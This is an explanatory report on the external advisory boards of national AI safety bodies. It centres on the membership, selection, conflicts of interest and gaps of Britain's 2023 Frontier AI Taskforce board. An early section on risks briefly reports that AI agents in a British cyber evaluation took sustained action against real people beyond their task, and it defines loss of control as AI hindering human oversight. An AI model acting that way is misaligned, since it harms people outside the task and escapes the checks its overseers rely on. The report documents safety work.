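# External advisory boards for national AI safety bodies: who sits on them and why

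## What AI safety bodies do and what advisory boards are for

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests or studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for a government. Britain, the United States and Canada each run one. Governments that set up such a body often also appoint an external advisory board, which advises the body but does not run it. The board's members come from outside the body's staff, though some are serving officials from elsewhere in the same government.

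### Testing, research and advice

Britain's body, the first, began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after companies release them, reports what it learns to policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and does or funds research on making the models safer. Testing mostly means giving a model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and measuring how far it gets. Testers also try to get past the developer's safeguards.

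The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, not a new kind of technology, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and has the commercial task of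 resisting foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome to American technology.

Canada founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and relies more on researchers outside government. The institute funds Canadian and foreign experts through CIFAR, a research organisation. It also runs its own projects on government priorities, including joint tests with institutes abroad and guidance for developers and the public.

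### The risks they study

Help with cyberattacks is the risk with the clearest measurements. A model that writes software well can also find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) warned that systems approaching human ability at programming could increase this threat. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then improved faster than both trends.

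For biological weapons, testers usually want to know about "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The fear is that a model could give a novice knowledge that used to take years of laboratory training. NIST's draft guidance on evaluating uplift is open for public comment until February 2027. Uplift is hard to test because the tester has to recognise a dangerous answer, which most AI researchers cannot do, and then be careful about publishing it. The British institute tests for help with chemistry as well as biology (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), and the US centre also includes chemical weapons in its testing.

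Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. The Canadian institute describes it as systems that "hinder human oversight". In August 2026 the British institute reported that this risk, which many people had treated as a matter for the future, had occurred on a small scale in its own testing. It had given AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) internet access for a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs in real time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

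No single profession covers all of this. People who train models seldom know virology, and much of what governments know about cyberattacks is secret. A safety body can hire some of the missing expertise, but not all of it. The British institute's interim director, for example, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A board is a cheap way to reach experts who would never take a full-time job there.

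### What a board can do, and what it usually cannot

Under the terms of reference in the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, members' formal task is to advise the minister and the Canadian institute on new research, emerging risks and the institute's priorities.

Members can also challenge what officials bring them. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), members should question the assumptions behind advice, including on subjects outside their own field. A member who thinks the committee's methods lack rigour can raise the concern with the chair, then with a senior official, and can ask for it to be recorded if it remains unresolved.

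The same code also encourages members to act as "knowledge brokers" who put officials in touch with people in their networks. These introductions may be as useful as anything members say in a meeting, because a new body competes with AI companies for staff and needs those companies' cooperation. Little of this work is recorded, however.

The credibility a board lends is easier to see than the advice it gives. The only mention of the advisory board on the British institute's public page is a line naming Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The line appears among the credentials of the institute's leaders and staff. The page does not describe what the board has advised.

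The limits are easiest to see in American law. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders who advise the US government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explain that such committees only advise, that federal officials make the final decision, and that a committee cannot require anyone to act on its reports. When a committee advises the president, the president must at least tell Congress what he proposes to do about its public recommendations, or why he will do nothing. Other committees do not get even that under the act. They do not control their own diaries either: a federal officer calls the meetings, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session, and members may not meet without that officer. Congress can write a stronger role into a particular statute, an exception that GSA's *What is FACA?* allows for.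 (GSA, the General Services Administration, oversees the system.)

British practice is more courteous but gives members little more power. According to the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, a minister who is inclined to reject a scientific committee's advice should normally meet the chair before making a final decision. The meeting gives the chair some protection against being ignored, but no power to veto the decision.

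Boards rarely control staff or money. In Britain and the United States, the sponsoring department normally supplies the committee's support. In Canada, the department provides the secretariat, may direct the group's work programme, and must approve any report before publication. Members of the Canadian group are volunteers who meet every six to eight weeks, normally by video, which is too infrequent for running an institute.

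### Expert panels, stakeholder forums and committees of officials

Advisory groups with names like "board", "council" and "panel" are of three kinds, and the European Union has one of each kind under its AI Act.

Members of an expert panel serve for their own expertise and do not represent anyone else. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, all serving in a personal capacity. Under *Article 68* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must be independent of every provider of AI systems and may not take instructions from anyone.

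Members of a stakeholder forum represent companies, civil society or other interests. The European Commission picked 174 members for its forum from more than 700 applications, and five public agencies and standards organisations hold permanent seats, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*.

The members of a committee of officials represent public authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, for example, each EU country sends one representative to the European AI Board for a three-year term.

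The differences matter most in practice for conflicts of interest, which are financial, professional or personal stakes that could sway a member's advice. In the United States, an outsider who joins a committee to give independent judgement usually counts as a temporary government employee and has to file a financial disclosure. A member who represents an industry or a union does not go through a conflict review, because everyone expects that member to be partial. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) give officials three options when an applicant's interests could compromise the applicant's independence. They can reject the applicant, exclude the applicant from certain discussions, or appoint the applicant as the representative of a shared interest instead. The third option means that someone whose shareholding rules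 them out as an independent expert may still be able to join as a stakeholder.

In practice, boards often combine different kinds of members. Canada's terms allow some members to serve as individuals and others to voice their organisation's view. The British code advises against including government officials as members of scientific committees because their presence could damage the committee's perceived independence, but Britain's 2023 AI board had several officials as members.

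### Three routes to a seat

The quickest way to appoint members is by personal invitation from a minister or a chair. Canada's minister for innovation appoints the members of the Canadian group under a broad description, which calls for leading experts in Canada from a range of regions and backgrounds, including industry, civil society and academia. The US committee act prescribes no selection method, so agency heads generally set their own unless a statute or presidential directive sets one. Some publish a notice asking for nominations. A personal invitation can bring in people who would never fill in an application form, such as the head of an intelligence agency, but outsiders cannot check the choice against a published standard.

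An open call with published criteria addresses that complaint but takes longer. The European Commission's general rules normally require a public call to select individuals and organisations, with stated selection criteria and at least four weeks to apply. If the Commission skips the call, it must still publish objective criteria for its choice. Applicants for the EU panel responded to the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The British code also favours open advertisement.

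An ex officio member sits on a board because of the job they hold and leaves the board when they leave the job. The US commission on childhood vaccines, for example, reserves non-voting seats for the director of the National Institutes of Health and the heads of two other health agencies, or their delegates. A list of names and job titles often does not show whether an official is an ex officio member or was invited personally. The difference becomes clear when the official changes jobs, because an ex officio seat passes to their successor.

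### Clearance, declarations and recusal

Security clearance is a government's permission to see secret material, granted after a background check. Under the British code, a committee's secretariat makes sure that members have the clearance their work requires.

A declaration of interests is a member's list of the jobs, investments, research funding and other ties that might influence their advice. Under Britain's code, a committee should publish these lists on its web page. The EU panel's declarations are also public.

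Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion in which one has a stake. Canada's group and British scientific committees both record recusals in their minutes.

### Sorting the members

Many members fit more than one category. Alex van Someren, who joined the British board in 2023, was the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and had earlier been a venture capital investor. David Duvenaud, a member of the Canadian group, is a University of Toronto professor who had recently spent a year and a half at the AI company Anthropic. Counting van Someren as an investor or Duvenaud as a company researcher would make their boards look different.

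For every board below, this report lists the post each member held at appointment first and earlier careers second. Van Someren is therefore listed as an official who previously worked in investment, and Duvenaud as an academic who previously worked in industry. If a member held two posts at appointment, the report lists both. The same rule applies to domain practitioners, who work in a field that AI affects, such as medicine, but do not build or study AI for a living. A person who left a company last month may still think much as they did there, and may still own its shares, so the report lists earlier careers as well.

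### The cases

This report starts with Britain's 2023 board and what happened to it after the Taskforce became an institute. The board's nearest counterparts are the American advisory bodies of 2024 to 2026 and Canada's group.

The EU panel fits this report's topic less closely, because it advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, as well as national authorities. It is included because it is well documented. The law states who may join, and the Commission has published the members' names, biographies and declarations, so outsiders can compare the members with the requirements.

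The last case predates the others and has nothing to do with AI. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an American board of scientists and security specialists, had to advise on whether two papers about bird flu were safe to publish. Its votes are on record, so the case shows what happened when members disagreed, which membership lists do not.

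## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce board of 2023

The British board advised a taskforce that ministers had originally planned mainly to develop AI and promote its use. Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in March 2023 to work on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and committed £100 million to it on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for computing infrastructure and public service procurement. Britain would have its own "sovereign" AI capabilities, and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. The plan included safety mostly as a way to win enough trust for businesses and the public to adopt the technology.

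Before the taskforce had a chair, Matt Clifford, who chaired a public research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), advised ministers on setting it up. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. Officials praised his commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Earlier that year he had warned in the Financial Times that the world needed to "slow down the race to God-like AI", according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

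By September 2023 the taskforce's priority was safety research, because Sunak planned to host a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that autumn. On 7 September, eight weeks before the summit, Hogarth published his first progress report, renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced the first seven members of its advisory board. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged the body's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. BusinessCloud reported that the Taskforce would still pursue its April plans to find new uses of AI in the public sector and strengthen British capabilities once the safety research was under way.

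### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

In April and June, the government said it had modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The Vaccine Taskforce's chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who reported to the Prime Minister. Hogarth was too, so ministers may have been copying the idea of putting an investor in charge.

They may have been, but neither announcement gives that as the reason. They said they were copying "agility and delegated authority", which Tech Monitor explained as the freedom to make decisions and investments faster than government normally can.

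The Frontier AI Taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce only in part. By September it was describing itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The department's most senior civil servant answered for its money, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. The Vaccine Taskforce existed largely to buy things, and in April the AI body had looked set to do the same. But on 12 September Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the money had so far gone mainly on hiring researchers, and that he had ten with frontier expertise (*Large language models*, 2023).

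Neither announcement mentions an advisory board, so the Vaccine Taskforce does not explain why the AI body had one.

### The seven members

Yoshua Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He had also called for regulation (McGrath, 2023, *Turing Prize laureate and GCHQ boss join Sunak’s AI taskforce*). In his statement on joining the board, Bengio complained that investment in protecting the public lagged far behind investment in making AI more capable.

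Paul Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Before that he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Hogarth's report announced a partnership with ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, which would help the Taskforce assess risks before the summit. Christiano was therefore advising a public body that was working with his own organisation, an overlap the report did not mention.

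Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security, had spent 18 years in the civil service working on national security, online harms and crime reduction. The Frontier AI Taskforce's biography of him originally gave only his job title followed by "IYKYK", which Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* spelled out as "if you know you know". A career summary later replaced the joke.

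Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ. Her published biography describes a career spent countering terrorists, cyber-criminals and hostile states, but does not list her earlier posts.

Alex van Someren was the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. He had previously been an entrepreneur and a venture capital investor in start-ups built on new science or engineering.

Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising general practitioner (GP), professor of GP education at the University of Birmingham, and a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners. Hogarth's report described her as the current chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, which brings together the professional bodies for doctors, while the university described her as the academy's former chair.

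Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was also the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit, the chair of ARIA, and a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, a company that backs people starting technology businesses. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* dates his recruitment to August, before the other members' appointments became public. He had spent the spring advising on the Taskforce's design.

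### Counting by post and by career

| Field | By post in September 2023 | By earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Collins, Keast-Butler, van Someren | Collins, Keast-Butler |
| AI research | Bengio, Christiano | Bengio, Christiano |
| Start-ups and investment | Clifford | Clifford, van Someren |
| Medicine | Stokes-Lampard | Stokes-Lampard |
| Other public posts | Clifford | none |

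Clifford appears twice in the middle column because he held both public and private posts. Only van Someren changes field when members are grouped by career instead of post, moving from security to investment. Security officials were the largest group by post, with three of the seven seats, but by career, security, AI research and investment had two members each. If Hogarth, whom the board advised, is included, investors become the largest group by career, with three of the eight people. The board could fairly be called either a security board or one with many venture capitalists.

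Four of the board's seven members had roles in the government that ran the Taskforce. Three were serving officials, and the fourth, Clifford, was not a career official but represented the Prime Minister and chaired a public agency. The board was therefore "external" only in the sense that its members came from outside the Taskforce.

The government described the board's membership inconsistently. On 7 September Hogarth said that its members came from "academia, industry, and government". Three weeks later, with the membership unchanged, a minister, Camrose (2023), told the House of Lords in *Artificial Intelligence* that they came from "the national security community, industry and the third sector" (charities and non-profits). Both descriptions include industry, but none of the seven members worked for a company that built frontier AI, though Clifford came closest through Entrepreneur First.

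### The reasons the government gave

Hogarth cited the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks when he argued to the Lords committee for mixing AI researchers with security officials. The British state already employed people who had spent their careers on those threats, but they were not working with the people who understood the models. AI companies had been left to work out the security implications of their own products. Hogarth wanted to connect the security specialists with the researchers. He named Bengio and Christiano from research and Keast-Butler and Collins from security as examples, and thought it was the first time the four had sat on a board together.

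Donelan (2023) later also argued, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge and could get private companies into legal trouble. She was explaining why the state should test models, and she did not mention the board. But if she was right, the Taskforce needed the cooperation of the agencies that hold this knowledge, and having the head of GCHQ on the board would help secure it.

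Stokes-Lampard, the board's doctor, was there to speak about uses of AI in everyday life, particularly the effect of chatbots on medical diagnosis, rather than to advise on biological weapons. Hogarth's report named biosecurity as one of two threats in its opening paragraph, but it introduced her as someone "beyond national security and AI research expertise". Hogarth told the Lords that he wanted someone who knew what it was like to see patients who had already diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Stokes-Lampard likewise hoped to explain how health and care work, what patients need from AI and how to use it appropriately, and she said she was "relieved" that the government was thinking about health and care at all.

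Her seat on the board fits the parts of the Taskforce's mission that had become lower priorities, and would be hard to explain by its safety work alone. According to the University of Birmingham, board members would contribute on public sector use of AI and its effects on wider society, as well as on safety.

Hogarth explained Clifford's appointment as a sign of how closely the Taskforce and the summit were working together. Van Someren's appointment had no stated reason beyond the general one for the security members. His biography mentions his years in venture capital, but the government never said it wanted an investor's view on the board, from him or from Clifford.

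### What critics inferred

Some commentators saw other motives in the same backgrounds. In the week of the summit, Byline Times (2023) published an investigation by The Citizens, a campaign group, into the people around the Taskforce. It warned of undue influence from private interests, and of decisions that might put a "neoliberal digital future" ahead of public safety. It also objected that some of these people were followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. In its own report, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), The Citizens argued that the backgrounds of the people driving the summit explained why the agenda included distant existential risks but not present harms.

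These inferences rest on biographies, which can show that someone had an opportunity or a motive to push a policy, but not that they did so. The argument also covers the Taskforce and the summit as a whole, and it fits the board less well than it fits Hogarth, whose fears about "God-like AI" were on record. Three of the seven members were security officials, and the dangers Hogarth described to the Lords, hacking and biological attacks, do not require a machine to escape human control.

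The critics did have some official support, though, as officials in the Taskforce's own department described its purpose in much the same terms. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* records an exchange at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that worked on how public bodies use data and algorithms. When CDEI's advisory board complained that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous, staff replied that for the Taskforce and the summit it meant "long-term frontier risks".

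### How the members got their seats

Nothing on the public record points to an open competition for board seats. Stokes-Lampard said she was "delighted to be asked", and Hogarth told the Lords that "we brought Helen on to the board". McGrath reported that the department said it had chosen the members after a "robust due diligence" process, but due diligence means checking people already under consideration and does not explain how their names came up. The Taskforce did advertise other openings. In his progress report, Hogarth asked researchers and technical organisations to get in touch, and hundreds of people applied for the technical jobs. About the board, he wrote only that more names would follow.

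The terms of reference are missing too. In October 2023 an MP asked the department for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older advisory group whose members' appointments had just ended. The minister's reply, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), gave only one of the council's terms, that members served for up to three years, and none of the Taskforce's. It also used the Taskforce's old name, which had changed seven weeks earlier.

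Hogarth told the Lords that his own post was unpaid and that he did it on top of his day job. Neither his report nor the ministers' answers mention fees for board members, how long they would serve or how often they would meet.

In December 2025 an MP asked for a list of every direct ministerial appointment in the department, meaning posts filled without the usual public competition. The list in *Public Appointments* (Murray, 2025) includes Hogarth as chair and Bengio and Clifford in other jobs, but no one as a member of the Taskforce's board. It may have gaps, because the minister relied on information that was already public for appointments before July 2024. Still, it suggests that the department never treated a seat on the board as a formal appointment, which would also explain why there is so little paperwork.

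The Taskforce could have been more open about its board, as other bodies in the same field were. The CDEI board's members went through the standard public appointments process, and the board kept minutes. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which is now in the same department, picks the outside members of its AI panel by invitation, as the Taskforce did, but it publishes the terms. Under those terms, GDS seeks 8 to 12 people from the private sector, academia and civil society, checks their backgrounds, pays them nothing and expects one or two hours a month. Publishing similar terms would have taken the Taskforce very little effort, even in the rush before a summit.

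The informality makes the board hard to classify. It looks like an expert panel, since the government described the members by their expertise and said each would give evidence-based advice in their own area. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that they had joined in an individual capacity, with some restriction on procurement deals. But the same sentence also called them representatives of their organisations, so it is weak evidence for whether they served as individuals or as representatives. It is also hard to see how the director of GCHQ could set aside GCHQ's interests.

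### Hogarth's shares and the conflict rules

The Taskforce relied on existing rules on conflicts of interest rather than writing special ones. Hogarth's report said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy and the business appointment rules, which limit the jobs people can take after leaving government.

Hogarth had the most difficult conflict of interest. He had personally invested in AI companies, including one of the three that had promised to let the Taskforce examine their models, so any test he oversaw could have changed the value of his shares. In June the government said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not name the companies.

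At the September hearing the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how the department was managing this. Hogarth said that he and the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had gone through every investment he had made. He admitted to "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares for it. Stowell suggested that the department publish the arrangements, for his protection as much as anyone's, and he welcomed the idea. When she wrote to the department to ask for them, Munby (2023) refused on 19 October. Munby replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive, and offered a summary and a meeting instead. The work was still unfinished four months into the job, since she wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding.

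Most of the details came out later in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025. Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to gain personally from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had judged it out of scope.

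The department fixed the price of the chair's share sales at the shares' value in June 2023, when he started, so that he gained nothing from later changes in the companies' value. Selling shares takes time, and without this rule, a chair who sold six months into the job could have profited from a rise that his own work or inside knowledge had helped to bring about.

He also could not take part in procurement decisions involving companies he had a stake in, or pass non-public information from the job to outside interests.

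But he stayed at Plural, his venture capital fund. He agreed to keep out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the Taskforce's scope, and to hold no direct economic interest in such companies except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. These are reasonable terms for someone who works in venture capital, but they rely on him to keep what he knows in one role out of the other, which outsiders would find hard to check. The arrangement as a whole was stricter than critics could have known in 2023, because the department had refused to show it to them.

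The board members attracted less attention. In September 2024 someone made a Freedom of Information request for Clifford's declarations of interest, including the one for his role at the AI Safety Institute, formerly the Taskforce. The requester noted that he held shares in Faculty. DSIT replied on 10 October and published a declaration the same day, 13 months after the board was announced, citing the public interest, according to its *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024). Clifford's interests drew more attention in September 2026, when he took a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA. The chair of the Commons science committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later.

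### Who was missing

Baroness Harding raised the most direct objection, five days after the announcement. Hogarth had just agreed with another witness that Britain had handled in vitro fertilisation well, thanks in part to the Warnock report of the 1980s. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and that Hogarth's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She asked how the Taskforce would deal with harms to vulnerable people in everyday life. She also doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good safeguards, because she thought the best scientific advances came from several disciplines working together.

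Hogarth answered that the Taskforce was only 11 weeks old and would name more members. He said the security risks were urgent and affected ordinary people too, citing the WannaCry ransomware attack, which had cost the health service £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. He pointed to Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view. He also argued that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing, so he was starting with the security risks.

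Harding accepted the point about Stokes-Lampard but asked him to reflect on the wider social questions. She could have pressed harder, because knowing what happens in a consulting room is useful but does not make a GP an ethicist or a spokesperson for the public. The argument about doing things in order is better, and it honestly explains why the board looked as it did. But it also means that social harms were not the priority, which was Harding's point.

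The Taskforce brought in some social expertise through secondments rather than board seats. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology, joined temporarily to help design tests of the social effects of AI.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, asked why the work, if it was about security, was not being done in the Ministry of Defence, since the United States had put its own task force in its defence department. He also warned that a central team of specialists can learn a technology quickly but then struggles to pass on what it has learned to the rest of an organisation. Lawrence had a stake in the subject, having served on the AI Council and as interim chair of the CDEI's advisory board, both of which the government closed that year.

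The closures made the criticism much stronger. According to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), the council had advised on data ethics, skills, regulation, security and defence. The CDEI board had examined tools already in use, such as systems for predicting welfare fraud. One of its former members told The Record that the Taskforce was "very focused" on generative AI and on longer-term security issues that it had yet to define. In both cases the government replied that the members had served fixed terms and that it would now draw on a wider pool of experts across the department. Officials would decide when to consult this pool, which could well have included several ethicists or social scientists, whereas a standing board meets as a group and can raise subjects that officials have not asked about.

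Trade unions had no seat either. In the same week as the board's announcement, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to draft a law on AI at work, with specialists in law, technology, politics, human resources and the voluntary sector. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations later signed an open letter about the exclusion of workers and affected communities. In a separate statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others warned that treating a narrow part of the AI industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate power further in the tech industry. Both the letter and the statement criticised the summit's guest list. They are often grouped with criticism of the board, but the board had no members from the big AI companies.

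The government did not explain the companies' absence from the board. The likely reason is that giving them seats would have undercut Hogarth's favourite argument, that without a neutral tester the companies would be "marking their own homework". They still had influence in another way, because the Taskforce depended on Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI for voluntary access to their models.

The board's least discussed gap was in biology. The Taskforce had named biological weapons as one of its two main examples of risk, yet none of the seven biographies mentions work in virology, microbiology or biosecurity. Hogarth's remarks to the Lords suggest that he may have expected the security members to bring in the government's own specialists. He had also said that other members would follow "in due course", but Donelan did not mention any new members when she wrote to the same committee on 2 November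 to say that the Taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute.

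## The British board since the Taskforce became an institute

When the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair and the Taskforce's existing board was to advise the new body, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper mentions the board in only half a sentence, without naming its members or describing its duties.

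The institute took over only the Taskforce's safety research and testing. Policy officials in the department kept the work of finding public sector uses for AI and building up British AI capabilities. That removed part of the reason for Helen Stokes-Lampard's seat, since she had joined largely to talk about AI in health care. The institute still planned to study AI's effects on society, so a GP's experience remained somewhat relevant.

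### Who is still a member

In September 2023, Hogarth promised more members, but web searches in December 2026 found no announcements of new members or departures. Two of the original seven have since taken jobs that would be hard to combine with a seat on the board.

Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, as Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported. Britain and the United States agreed that month to work together on testing, so he may well have kept in touch with the British institute, but as an official of a partner government rather than as an outside expert.

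Matt Clifford's seat is the best documented. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates it from 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit, and lists it as "ongoing" in February 2025. The register also counts the seat among his appointments in the department, which suggests that his, at least, had some formal status, although the department's later list of ministerial appointments omitted it. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as the advisory board's vice-chair in January 2026. That entry may have been out of date, because it also included his post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which he had left in July 2025, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025).

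The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that Clifford left ARIA in September 2026 over his new job at Anthropic. No statement turned up on whether he also left the institute's board. If he did not, an Anthropic employee has a seat on the board of a body that tests Anthropic's models. The 2023 board avoided that problem because it had no members from the frontier companies.

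Yoshua Bengio is the only board member the institute still names. It last named Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser, in May 2024. Without the terms of reference, outsiders cannot tell whether those two sat ex officio.

### What is on the public record

The December 2026 searches also covered the board's minutes, its terms of reference, and Freedom of Information releases and parliamentary questions about its work. They found only the 2023 question about the Taskforce's terms and the 2024 release about Clifford's interests.

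The 2024 release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024), included an appointment letter and conflict-of-interest terms for Clifford's six-week review of AI opportunities that summer. A similar letter for his board seat may exist but fall outside the release, because the requester asked only for correspondence from July and August 2024.

Whether the board still meets is unknown. The last clear sign of activity is in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), in which Hogarth thanked the members for supporting the institute over the past year. The institute's "about" page still describes the board in the present tense, but other details on the page are out of date. It names an interim director and a chief technology officer who have left those posts, and it places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,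 which the government has since scrapped. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*.

The board may have become less useful, though this is a guess. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that some of its employees came from the intelligence agencies. Hogarth had wanted the board to bring security specialists and AI researchers together, and by then they were working in the same building. He could also ring any of the members without calling a meeting. A less useful board would fit both the silence and the lack of any announcement that it had closed.

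Secrecy can explain only some of the gaps. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and minutes of a discussion with the head of GCHQ might be unpublishable. But terms of reference don't need the same secrecy. The Ministry of Defence, which also handles secret material, publishes the terms, membership and minutes of its AI ethics panel. The Government Digital Service's AI panel first met on 2 March 2026, and GDS (2026) published summary minutes two months later.

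Parliament has also had trouble getting time with the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a date, which then fell when MPs were away. His inquiry was about AI and jobs, not the board, but if a board published its advice, MPs could read it while waiting for a meeting.

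### How the institute has described the board

In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the board consisted of "National Security, technical and other specialists". On the 2026 "about" page, it "comprises national security and machine learning leaders". The "other specialists", presumably including the GP, may have left, but the change in wording alone doesn't establish this.

The wording is poor evidence for that. The AI Security Institute's website summarises its September 2023 progress report with almost the same phrase, "national security and ML leaders", although the GP had just joined at the time. The website only opened in May 2024, so the summary may have been written well after the date it carries, but it still describes the original seven members and leaves out the GP and the investors. Both phrases are short advertisements for the institute and mention the members most likely to impress.

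### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and assess frontier risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

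Kyle's explanations for the new name are not entirely consistent. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and in the press release he promised that its work would not change. But in a letter on the same day as the statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) gave the chair of the Commons science committee reasons for a change. He wrote that it brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it, and that the AI capabilities that matter most for national security had clearly risen over 18 months.

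Under its revised remit, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with those subjects. The founding paper of November 2023 had set a much broader remit, defining AI safety to include psychological, social and economic harms. It made "societal impacts" one of four priorities for testing, with biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the examples, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

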